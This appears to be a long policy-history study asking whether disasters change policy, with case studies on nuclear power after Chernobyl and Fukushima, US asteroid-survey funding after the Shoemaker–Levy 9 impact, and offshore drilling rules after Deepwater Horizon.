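Sweden received heavy fallout and had a strong anti-nuclear movement, yet its policy changed less. The dispute over nuclear power had peaked earlier. After Three Mile Island, the governing and opposition parties agreed to hold a referendum. It took place in 1980, and parliament then resolved to close all the reactors by 2010. Daniel Nohrstedt's thesis *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft* (2007) uses internal government documents to explain the referendum mainly by party strategy. Leaders wanted to keep a divisive issue from damaging them, and learning about reactor safety was secondary.

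After Chernobyl, Sweden's government faced pressure to close the country's reactors sooner. In 1988 parliament set dates in 1995 and 1996 for the first two closures but kept the 2010 deadline for the full phase-out. In 1991 three parties agreed to drop the two earlier dates. Nohrstedt examined why the government did not speed up the whole phase-out and found that learning and strategy together explained this better than the weakness of the anti-nuclear minority alone. Policymakers can learn from a disaster and still conclude that it does not justify a new policy.

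Sweden closed two reactors, in 1999 and 2005, but by then the reasons had more to do with bargaining between parties than with the accident. The government abandoned the phase-out on 5 February 2009, and parliament voted the next year to allow replacement reactors (Bergenäs, *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*). *The Will of the People*, a history of Swedish nuclear policy, traces these reversals to party competition and changes of government, and finds that most Swedish parties have changed sides over the years.

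### France and the United States

France got about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986, and every large party supported the nuclear programme. On 6 May the agriculture ministry announced that France was too far from Chernobyl to have received any fallout, but fallout had reached eastern France and Corsica. The ministry's claim became notorious, and citizens founded an independent laboratory to measure radiation for themselves. But no party capable of governing took up the issue, and builders began work on two new reactors at Civaux within the next five years. France ordered few reactors after that, but mainly because it already had more than it needed.

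In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in 1989 that its regulations needed no immediate change after Chernobyl. American commercial reactors did not combine graphite and boiling water as Chernobyl's RBMK reactor did, they shut down faster, and they had strong containment buildings. The NRC had also just spent several years rewriting its rules after Three Mile Island. Kahn's analysis of congressional votes showed that members of Congress became no more willing to regulate after the accident.

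One American reactor, the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, resembled Chernobyl's. It had a water-cooled graphite core and no conventional containment building. The Department of Energy, which used it to make plutonium and electricity, shut it for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it. Chernobyl was not the only reason, because the government also needed less plutonium by then, but the accident brought immediate scrutiny to a reactor that had run for more than twenty years.

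The accident affected a few other American plants through the rules made after Three Mile Island. In September 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts cited Chernobyl when he refused to draw up evacuation plans for the part of his state near the new Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant without a state's cooperation, and Seabrook opened in 1990.

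### What made the difference

The amount of harm explains surprisingly little of the difference between countries. Sweden had more fallout than most of Italy but changed its policy less. Ukraine, where the accident happened, banned reactor construction in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, during an energy shortage. It kept running other reactors at the Chernobyl plant until 2000. Belarus, which received the largest share of the fallout, opened its first nuclear plant in 2020.

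Dependence on nuclear power explains more. It was far easier for Italy to give up three reactors than it would have been for France to give up dozens. But the United States, which got only about a sixth of its electricity from reactors, also kept them, so low dependence made a phase-out easier but was not enough to cause one.

Earlier conflict over nuclear power could make policy change after Chernobyl either more or less likely. In Italy the dispute was unresolved, so a shock could decide it. Swedish parties had already reached a settlement promising to end nuclear power in 2010, so they could express concern in 1986 without reopening it. Where parties had barely disagreed about nuclear power, as in France, its opponents had nobody to take their case into government.

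Party competition then determined which governments changed policy. The West German Social Democrats adopted a nuclear phase-out as their policy in August 1986, but they were in opposition and did not enter federal government with the Greens until 1998. The phase-out law followed in 2002. It came too long after Chernobyl to be credited to the accident alone, though it seems unlikely that the party would have held the same policy without it.

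Nohrstedt lists reasoning by analogy among the factors behind policy change after a crisis, and officials everywhere had to decide whether Chernobyl was like their own plants. Every Western government could truthfully say that the design was foreign. The Soviet authorities had taken much the same attitude to Three Mile Island, and the IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that they had not acted on its lessons about training and operating experience. Calling the Chernobyl accident foreign worked in France but not in Italy, and it seems to have been an effective defence only where no important party wanted to attack it.

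### Fukushima as a second test

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Officials elsewhere had been able to dismiss Chernobyl as the failure of a secretive state with an unusual reactor, but this was harder to do with Fukushima because the plant used an American design and was in a rich democracy.

Germany acted fastest. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami she suspended the extension, and the government soon had eight reactors out of service. Later that month her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, one of its strongholds, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, roughly when the 2002 law would have closed them. Germany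 therefore returned to its earlier policy after Fukushima, which fits the release hypothesis well. Merkel, a former physicist, said the accident had changed her mind about the risk, but it did not change the minds of most other leaders.

France did not follow, though it added emergency equipment to its plants. The Socialists promised in an electoral pact with the Greens to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half. Parliament wrote that target into law in 2015 and repealed it in 2023. Only the two reactors at Fessenheim, the country's oldest plant, closed.

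| | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed all its reactors by 1990 | Voters blocked a planned return to nuclear power in June 2011 | No reactors, but the government wants them back |
| Germany | No phase-out until the law of 2002 | Voted to close all reactors by 2022 | No reactors since April 2023 |
| Sweden | Set two early closure dates and dropped them | New restrictions from 2014, after a change of government | Six reactors, with new ones planned |
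| France | Went on building | Added equipment and set a target that it later repealed | 57 reactors, with at least six more planned |
| United States | Left its commercial reactor rules largely alone | Required new safety equipment | More than 90 reactors, and a push for faster licensing |

The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2026) cites a 2023 Swedish government plan to allow reactors at more sites, the opposite of what parliament promised in 1980.

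Governments produced no new treaty after Fukushima. The IAEA's members agreed on a non-binding action plan that emphasized carrying out the existing conventions. Switzerland proposed a stricter Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration. Governments had already established the duty to warn that was missing at the time of Chernobyl.

The American response shows that resemblance between a country's reactors and the damaged ones matters more for safety rules than for whether the country keeps nuclear power. The NRC found little to change after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and in 2012 it required better vents on the 23 American reactors with the same kind of containment as the damaged ones and on those with a closely related type. No major party proposed closing these reactors.

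## Did the Shoemaker–Levy 9 impact cause the asteroid surveys?

In July 1994 about twenty fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and raised dark clouds roughly as large as the Earth. The impacts harmed nobody. That same week a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to require NASA to catalogue every large asteroid and comet whose orbit crosses the Earth's. NASA now spends tens of millions of dollars a year on the search. The timing of the vote suggests that the comet was responsible, but does not prove it.

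Astronomers had been searching for near-Earth asteroids since 1973 and had given Congress a plan for a full survey in 1992. After the impacts, NASA took almost four years to commit to the survey. The comet helped turn a neglected plan into an instruction but had little visible effect on funding.

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Evidence | Astronomers begin the first dedicated search for near-Earth asteroids |
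| 1980 | Evidence | Scientists propose that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs |
| March 1989 | Event | An asteroid passes the Earth, and astronomers notice it only afterwards |
| 1990 | Instruction | Congress asks NASA to study the hazard |
| 1992 | Evidence | A NASA committee proposes the Spaceguard Survey |
| July 1994 | Event | Shoemaker–Levy 9 hits Jupiter |
| July 1994 | Instruction | A House committee votes for a ten-year catalogue |
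| June 1995 | Evidence | A second NASA committee publishes a cheaper plan |
| By May 1998 | Money | NASA doubles its search budget to $3 million |
| May 1998 | Commitment | NASA promises to find 90 per cent of objects over 1 km within ten years |
| December 2005 | Instruction | Congress extends the 90 per cent goal to objects of 140 m or more |
| 2010–2014 | Money | The search budget rises from $5.8 million to $40.5 million |
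| February 2013 | Event | A meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk in Russia |
| January 2025 | Event | The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 will hit the Earth passes 1 per cent |

### What astronomers knew by 1992

By 1941, astronomers had used a handful of discoveries to estimate the number of large Earth-crossing asteroids. They knew of only 13 by 1972, and had found most of those while looking for something else. The next year Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began photographing the sky each month with a small telescope at Palomar Observatory in California.

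In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues found high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay that formed when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in many asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight. Geologists later linked the extinction to a buried crater about 180 km wide on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Shoemaker led a workshop on the danger of impacts in 1981, but the subject drew little political interest for most of the 1980s.

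In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only days later. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, briefed interested members of Congress that year. George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who became chairman of the House science committee in 1991, took up the cause. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999) reprints the committee's reasoning that an impact was extremely unlikely but its consequences would be so large that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

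The committee asked for two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. Morrison chaired the first. In NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), his team estimated that about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids were wider than 1 km, roughly the size at which an impact could damage the global climate. Astronomers had found fewer than 10 per cent of them, and fewer than a dozen full-time workers were searching worldwide. At that rate, a nearly complete census would take several centuries, but six new telescopes and a centre to compute orbits would shorten it to about 25 years. The team proposed $47 million of new NASA spending over eight years, with other countries paying more than half of the total cost.

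Their argument rested on a calculation. An impact that would kill a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years, so a person's annual chance of dying in one is 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2 million. Over a lifetime, Morrison put the risk at about 1 in 20,000, similar to the risk of dying in an air crash. But air crashes kill people every year, while a member of Congress could expect to serve a whole career without an asteroid killing anyone.

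A census also differs from most safety measures because it can remove almost all the uncertainty. Asteroids have predictable orbits, so once astronomers have tracked one, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. If it is on course to hit the Earth, they will probably have decades to deflect it.

Congress did not fund the plan. At a hearing in March 1993, Brown acknowledged the political difficulty: "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid."

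### What the comet added

In the same week as Brown's hearing, Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy found a broken comet near Jupiter. By late May, astronomers had calculated that it would probably hit the planet in July 1994.

The first fragment hit on 16 July. The explosions were larger than many scientists had expected, and they lent "new respectability" to the people who wanted a search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward*. The House committee voted that week to require NASA to catalogue, within ten years and "to the extent practicable", all Earth-crossing objects wider than 1 km. Several scientists lobbied the Air Force to lend its satellite-tracking telescopes. Others, including Mark Sykes, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, thought the danger trivial.

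The impacts meet some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were rare, and the public and Congress saw the pictures at the same time. They also met the harm condition by revealing the possibility of harm, as the Three Mile Island accident did. But they were not sudden, since astronomers had more than a year's notice, and it is a stretch to call everyone on Earth a definable community.

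The notice may have helped the advocates by letting them prepare their arguments for a known date. It is unclear whether Brown timed the vote to coincide with the impacts, since his committee was working on its NASA bill that summer anyway.

The impacts on Jupiter gave little new evidence about the danger to the Earth. Shoemaker estimated that a comet of that size hits Jupiter about every 1,000 years and the Earth about every 100 million years, because Jupiter is a much larger target. But the impacts did give people a memorable picture of a collision, which the unprecedented hazards Wiener describes lack, and they did so without any victims.

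No industry was responsible for the asteroid hazard, so none fought the proposal, as oil and nuclear companies did after their accidents. But there were also no injured residents to press for action. Politicians could therefore easily tell NASA to make a catalogue and then neglect to fund it.

### Four years without much money

In August 1994 NASA appointed an eight-member committee, chaired by Eugene Shoemaker, to plan the catalogue. The House committee wanted the plan by February 1995, and it appeared that June as NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*. Better electronic detectors, which the Air Force had paid to develop, meant that astronomers needed fewer and smaller telescopes than Morrison's team had proposed. Shoemaker's committee estimated that a system costing $24 million over five years could find 60 to 70 per cent of the large objects in ten years and more than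 90 per cent in fifteen. With help from the Air Force and other countries, it might reach 90 per cent in ten. At NASA's existing spending of about $1 million a year, astronomers would find only about a quarter of the objects in ten years.

NASA did not adopt the budget, probably in part because it had no legal duty to do so. Congress enacted no NASA authorisation law between 1992 and 2000, so the 1994 amendment never became law. Two other likely reasons are that Brown lost the chairmanship in January 1995, after his party lost the House, and that NASA faced what the Shoemaker committee itself called a "severe fiscal environment". NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* lists no hearing on the subject between March 1993 and May 1998. If that list is complete, Congress held none for almost four years after the impact.

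The search did improve in that time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Air Force began using a telescope in Hawaii, though only six nights a month. In New Mexico, the Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, adapted equipment built for tracking satellites. Its project, LINEAR, was soon finding nearly twice as many potentially hazardous asteroids as all other searches combined. Part of the progress after 1994 therefore came from technology the Air Force had developed for other purposes.

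On 21 May 1998 a House subcommittee questioned NASA about its search for asteroids. Clark Chapman, an astronomer who had worked with both committees, testified that "very little if anything" had come of their recommendations. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) wrote that astronomers had charted only about 245 of the 2,000 large objects and, at the current rate, would need nearly a century to reach 90 per cent. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing, the Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million for a satellite to send home pictures of the Earth but not a few million for the asteroid search. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, asked whether it took a calamity before anyone would take something seriously.

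Carl Pilcher, NASA's witness, promised that the agency would find 90 per cent of the objects over 1 km within a decade. He said that NASA had doubled the budget to $3 million and would not let it fall below that. NASA had accepted the goal of the 1995 plan without funding it in full. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* put the shortfall at about $1 million a year. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, which he sent to the subcommittee, Chapman (1998) wrote that the money would mainly upgrade four existing searches. It did not seem to cover a larger centre for processing the discoveries, or time on big telescopes to study what the objects were made of.

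The critics were too pessimistic. Astronomers had found more than 600 of the large objects by late 2002, and NASA announced in 2011 that they had found more than 90 per cent, about three years late. They did this without the new 2-metre telescope Shoemaker's committee had wanted. The task was easier because there were only about 1,000 large objects to find, half the number scientists had estimated in 1992.

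### Brown, the astronomers and the films

NASA dates its observation programme to 1998. Hollywood released two films about impact threats that year: *Deep Impact*, in which a comet hits the Earth, opened two weeks before the hearing, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, followed in July. In March, astronomers had announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might pass very close to the Earth in 2028, or even hit it. They withdrew the warning within a day. Chapman pointed out that data showing the asteroid was safe had been on the internet for more than two months, but nobody had money to analyse them.

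The films probably explain some of the interest in the hearing, but they did not cause the budget increase. RFE/RL reported that NASA had doubled the budget while Hollywood was still making the films. Chapman testified that NASA had already put the 90 per cent goal in its strategic plan, though without funding for it. The films and the March scare may have helped by leading NASA to repeat the goal publicly to a subcommittee that could hold it to the promise.

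Brown's role was larger and started earlier. He was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and he backed the first request to NASA several years before anyone had seen the comet. He also chaired the committee that voted in July 1994. After he lost the chairmanship, pressure on NASA weakened until Rohrabacher, who praised Brown at the start of the 1998 hearing, took up the subject.

The astronomers supplied nearly everything else. Shoemaker had started the searches, co-discovered the comet and chaired the committee that wrote the 1995 plan. Morrison wrote the 1992 plan and sat on Shoemaker's committee. Like the earthquake engineers in Birkland's hearings, they had a proposal ready when the public started paying attention. Much of the history of the campaign comes from the astronomers themselves, so it may give them too much credit.

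Comparing countries helps test how much the comet could do by itself, since people everywhere saw the same pictures. Australia stopped supporting its search, one of the few in the southern hemisphere, within about two years of the impacts. Russia had more reason than most to worry, because an object had flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, but its government had no money to spare. The United States was the only country with a finished plan, a large space agency and a committee chairman who cared about the subject, and it was the only one to build a survey on this scale.

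The comet therefore seems to have prompted the July 1994 vote and the creation of Shoemaker's committee, and its influence on the 1998 goal was indirect. The release hypothesis fits the vote, because the House committee adopted the central aim of the 1992 proposal after that proposal had stalled. The hypothesis explains the funding less well. NASA roughly tripled its spending within five years of the impacts, but only from $1 million to $3 million, and the increase came late.

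### A law that followed no impact

Astronomers next wanted to find smaller objects. An asteroid 140 metres wide could destroy a large region, though it would not threaten civilisation, and such objects hit the Earth far more often than those over 1 km. At a hearing in October 2002, a House subcommittee asked whether the survey should be extended. SpaceNews reported that Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a complete search for smaller objects "premature". In 2003, however, a NASA study team recommended looking for objects down to 140 metres, and campaigners pressed for a wider search in *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003).

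In December 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act as part of a NASA law. It required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020. Astronomers had seen no major impact on the Earth or any other planet in the years just before the act. In December 2004 they briefly put the chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029 at more than 2 per cent, but new data ruled out an impact that year within days. The alarm may have helped the bill, but the campaign for a wider search had started earlier, so the act fits the evidence hypothesis better than the event hypothesis.

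But Congress did not provide the money. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start a new programme, and a House subcommittee held another hearing. NASA missed the 2020 deadline. Astronomers had found about 24 per cent of the objects by September 2014 and about 45 per cent by April 2025, according to a 2025 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, they would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s.

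### Does the budget jump after an event?

A U.S. fiscal year starts in the October before the calendar year it is named after, and the White House usually sends Congress its budget request about eight months earlier. The first regular budget that could include a response to the impacts of July 1994 was therefore the one for fiscal 1996.

The figures below come from several documents that define the search slightly differently, so small changes mean little. The figures for 2008 to 2019 are from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Dreier is a policy specialist at the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for asteroid searches. The table leaves out the cost of spacecraft.

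| Fiscal year | Search budget ($ million) | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 | Impacts on Jupiter the previous July |
| 1998 | 3 | Doubled before the May hearing |
| 2001 and 2002 | 3.5 each | |
| 2008 | 3.3 | Third year after the 2005 act |
| 2009 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 7.8 | White House asked for 20.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | Chelyabinsk explosion in February |
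| 2014 | 40.5 | White House had settled its request before Chelyabinsk |
| 2015 | 40.0 | First request after Chelyabinsk |
| 2016 | 43.6 | |
| 2017 | 43.9 | |
| 2018 | 35.0 | |
| 2019 | 59.0 | |
| 2025 | 41 | Alarm over 2024 YR4 in January and February |

Spending on the asteroid search did not jump after the 1994 impact. The Shoemaker committee asked for $4.3 million in the first year, but the budget was still only about $1.5 million before NASA doubled it. Spending did not rise sharply after the 1998 hearing either. After inflation, the 2008 budget was smaller than the 1998 budget. Dreier notes that NASA then spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff.

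The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 is a better test, because it met Birkland's conditions much more fully than the comet did. Although only about 18 metres wide, it blew out windows across the city and injured more than 1,000 people, and nobody had detected it beforehand. House and Senate committees held hearings within five weeks. The search budget doubled in fiscal 2014, but Dreier points out that the White House had finished that request before the meteor exploded. The fiscal 2015 budget, the first in which officials could have reacted, was about the same as the year before.

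Chelyabinsk may still have helped to secure funding and to bring about NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Congress had cut the White House's request severely in fiscal 2011 but granted the full amount in fiscal 2014, after the explosion. NASA set up the office in 2016, also after the explosion, and *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, NASA's official history (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg 2022), connects it to a growing concern about impacts. The auditors give a more ordinary explanation. NASA officials justified the office by citing a 2014 audit, which had found one manager running a loose collection of projects.

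The available remedy also did not fit the Chelyabinsk explosion, because a survey of objects 140 metres or wider would not have found an 18-metre one. Taken at face value, the explosion was a reason to build a warning system for much smaller objects rather than to speed up the existing survey.

Dreier traces the large increases to other parts of NASA. In 2010 President Obama cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead. In its fiscal 2011 budget request, NASA argued that a better search would find places for them to go. The fiscal 2014 request had a similar purpose, since NASA now planned to move a small asteroid close to the Moon and needed to find a suitable one. NASA also cited a 2010 report by the National Research Council, a body of scientific advisers, on how more money would speed up the search. Evidence therefore had some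 influence, but five years after the 2005 act the safety argument was no stronger than before, while the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid was a new reason to search. Budget requests are written to persuade Congress, so their stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the timing supports Dreier.

Almost any increase in funding follows some event that could seem to have caused it. In July 2009 an object hit Jupiter and left a dark scar about the size of the Pacific Ocean. Seven months later the White House asked for five times as much money for the asteroid search. A historian who had only those two dates might conclude that an impact on Jupiter had again led to an increase.

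### The search in 2026

By the mid-2020s NASA was spending about $200 million a year on planetary defence, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, but much of that paid for spacecraft. In 2022 a NASA probe hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in the first test of asteroid deflection. Members of Congress had started funding the probe before NASA formally asked for it. Dreier thinks this was because a laboratory in Maryland needed the work.

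The next spacecraft is NEO Surveyor, a telescope designed to meet the goal of the 2005 act. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it should find dark ones. It should also find some that approach from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot look. Earlier versions lost out to purely scientific missions. In 2020 auditors recommended that NASA seek the money to meet the act's goal, but the White House's request for fiscal 2023 proposed a two-year delay (SpacePolicyOnline, *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*). Later in 2022 Congress told NASA to make the telescope a priority. The delay helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

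The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 came while engineers were building the telescope. Astronomers discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. In January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 per cent, and NASA had to notify other federal agencies and the United Nations under a formal procedure it had lacked in 2014. The estimate passed 3 per cent in February before further observations reduced it to almost nothing. Astronomers handled the episode far better than the 1997 XF11 scare, using procedures that NASA had written well before anyone saw the asteroid.

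So far there is little sign that the alarm brought in more money. After inflation, the $41 million observation budget for fiscal 2025 was worth about a quarter less than the 2014 budget. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026, published in May 2025, proposed cancelling a spacecraft's visit to the asteroid Apophis, which is due to pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. The same month a House subcommittee held a hearing on planetary defence, and NASA could not yet say how the proposed cuts would affect its work, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. The auditors found that month that only one full-time civil servant oversaw the Planetary Defense Coordination Office.

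NASA has committed to launching NEO Surveyor by June 2028, and David reports that the telescope could be ready as early as September 2027. Its managers expect it to need ten to twelve years to reach the 90 per cent goal. NASA would then finish the survey around 2040, about 20 years after the deadline Congress set.

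## Why did Deepwater Horizon produce new rules but no new drilling-safety law?

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. Within eighteen months the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, had imposed and lifted a drilling moratorium, issued two major safety rules and broken up its agency that oversaw drilling. Congress passed no law to make drilling safer. Its main law on the spill, the RESTORE Act of 2012, dealt with how the fines would be spent. After the much smaller Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, Congress had passed the far-reaching Oil Pollution Act of 1990 without a single vote against.

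### Fourteen years of oil-spill bills

The tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Walter Jones, the North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, had introduced an oil-spill bill eight days earlier, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the federal ocean agency NOAA.

Its main idea dated from 1975. Several laws then covered different kinds of spill, each with its own fund and limits. At Congress's request, the Attorney General proposed a single system in which whoever spilled the oil would pay up to a limit and an industry-financed fund would cover the rest. Jones's committee approved a version in every Congress from then on. The full House passed a version in five of those Congresses, including by 322 to 59 in 1977 and by 288 to 11 in 1980. Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation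 and Liability Legislation*, attributed the repeated failure mainly to a dispute over whether the federal system should override the states' own spill laws and funds.

Larger spills had not settled that dispute. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in Mexican waters leaked at least 125 million gallons in 1979 and 1980. Love Canal even set the oil-spill bill back. In 1980 the bill's supporters attached it to the hazardous-waste bill that became Superfund, but negotiators dropped the oil provisions.

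In 1989 the proposal was still further along than most stalled bills get. Congress had approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel in 1986 to finance the fund, but only on condition that Congress passed the rest of the system by a deadline, which it later extended to the end of 1990.

### What Exxon Valdez changed

The Senate passed an oil-spill bill in August 1989, and the House passed its version in November by 375 to 5. The Exxon Valdez spill also changed the law's content. In June, Jones had persuaded his committee, by 26 votes to 16, to override state liability laws. Within three days, ships spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel. In November the House voted to let states keep stricter laws. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributed the oil industry's loss of influence to the Exxon Valdez and to the new Bush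 administration's interest in the environment.

Negotiators from the two chambers then made little progress for months. In June, Crow (1990) suggested in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push them to agree. Both chambers passed the final bill unanimously in August 1990, less than five months before the deadline for the tax, and President George H. W. Bush signed it as the Oil Pollution Act.

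The act set up a fund that could pay up to $1 billion per spill, required companies to have response plans and phased out single-hulled tankers. The fund fits the release hypothesis closely, because the proposal for it had stalled for 14 years and then passed in much the same form. But the spill helped to defeat the bill's sponsor on the issue of state laws.

The act also capped an offshore well owner's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of the full cost of removing the oil. A policy analyst who had followed the debate said that Bush threatened to veto the bill unless it included a cap (Mulkern, 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*). Twenty years later, that cap became one of the main obstacles to a new law.

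### Warnings about blowout preventers

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves, several storeys high, that sits on top of a well. If oil or gas starts to rise out of control, the crew can close the valves. As a last resort, they can use the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior agency that regulated offshore drilling, paid for several studies of blowout preventers. In July 2001 one recommended that every deepwater preventer have two blind shear rams. In 2002 the consultants West Engineering Services examined 14 rigs, and the MMS's *Review of Shear Ram Capabilities* (2004) summarises the results. On seven rigs, nobody had tested whether the ram could cut the pipe. Five of the other seven rams cut it in a workshop, but only three of six did so under the conditions expected at sea.

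West Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004), a follow-up for the MMS, reported that only three of 14 new rigs "were found able to shear pipe at their maximum rated water depths". The other 11 would not necessarily have failed, since half the rigs were not tested. More worryingly, many companies did not know whether their last line of defence worked. The tests were useful, because two rigs had their equipment modified afterwards.

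The MMS rewrote its drilling rules in 2003 without requiring a second ram, according to *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The rules did require companies to show that their rams could cut the pipe they were using, but the engineer who reviewed applications in the MMS's New Orleans district later testified that nobody had told him to look for this information. The memo also describes how the MMS considered rules on cementing, which seals the gap around a well's steel lining, and dropped the idea after an association of 70 oil companies objected. At Macondo, the cement failed first, and then the blowout preventer failed too.

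The warnings did not match the accident exactly. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, concluded that the preventer was not capable of cutting the drill pipe. But investigators also found that the pipe had bent to one side, partly out of reach of the blades, and the MMS studies had mainly covered whether rams were strong enough to cut the pipe.

### Two precursors and a conflicted regulator

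On 21 August 2009 the Montara well off north-western Australia blew out and leaked for ten weeks. As at Macondo, the cement at the bottom of the well had failed and the crew lacked a reliable second barrier. The official Australian inquiry published its report in November 2010, seven months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

The second precursor occurred in December 2009 on another rig owned by Transocean, the Deepwater Horizon's owner. Drilling mud spewed onto the floor of the rig, in the British North Sea, but its crew shut the well in time. British officials kept the report confidential, and Transocean's advice to its rigs did not reach the Deepwater Horizon, according to OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*. American regulators had little chance of spotting such patterns in US waters, because companies had no legal duty to report near misses. The MMS had proposed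 collecting more data on incidents but dropped the proposal when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about the cost.

The history of that proposal comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a body that President Obama set up in May 2010 to investigate the disaster. The commission blamed much of the MMS's weakness on its conflicting duties. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and policed their safety. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of Gulf water grew from 65 to 602, but the agency still had about 60 inspectors in the region.

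The MMS considered several of the relevant proposals and gave way to the industry's objections, whereas nobody with authority had considered and rejected Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island. The MMS case is closer to the pattern Olson described, in which a few companies with much to lose outweigh a public that is not paying attention.

### What Interior did without Congress

In May 2010 the Interior Department's *Increased Safety Measures Report* recommended a six-month halt to new deepwater wells drilled from floating rigs. A federal judge blocked the first moratorium in June, and Interior issued a revised one in July and lifted it in October.

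Two rules followed that autumn. The drilling safety rule tightened the standards for well design and cementing, and required an independent check that shear rams could cut the pipe in use. Nobody had reviewed the information on the rams' cutting ability under the 2003 rule. The other rule made companies adopt a formal safety management system, which the MMS had tried to require under several administrations despite industry opposition. The safety management rule therefore fits the release hypothesis about as well as the oil-spill fund does.

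Interior Secretary Ken Salazar also broke up the MMS, which he could do by order because an earlier Interior secretary had created it that way in 1982. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing and planning (the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, or BOEM), another handled safety and enforcement (the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, or BSEE), and a separate office collected revenue. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the break-up to public and political views about how to balance oil production, revenue and environmental protection, and calls it perhaps the most dramatic permanent reform after the spill.

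The commission made its own recommendations in January 2011. The table shows what became of some of the main ones.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An independent safety agency within Interior | Partly met: Interior created BSEE, but without the independence the commission wanted |
| Regular outside audits of safety-management systems | Met by a rule in 2013 |
| A "safety case" for risky wells, in which the company must show that it has identified and controlled the dangers | Not met |
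| An industry safety institute | Partly met: the industry founded one in 2011, but inside its own trade association |
| A much higher liability cap | Not met: Interior only adjusted it for inflation, to about $134 million in 2014 |
| Legal protection for offshore workers who report safety problems | Not met: the House passed a bill, but the Senate did not |
| 80 per cent of water-pollution fines for restoring the Gulf | Met by the RESTORE Act |

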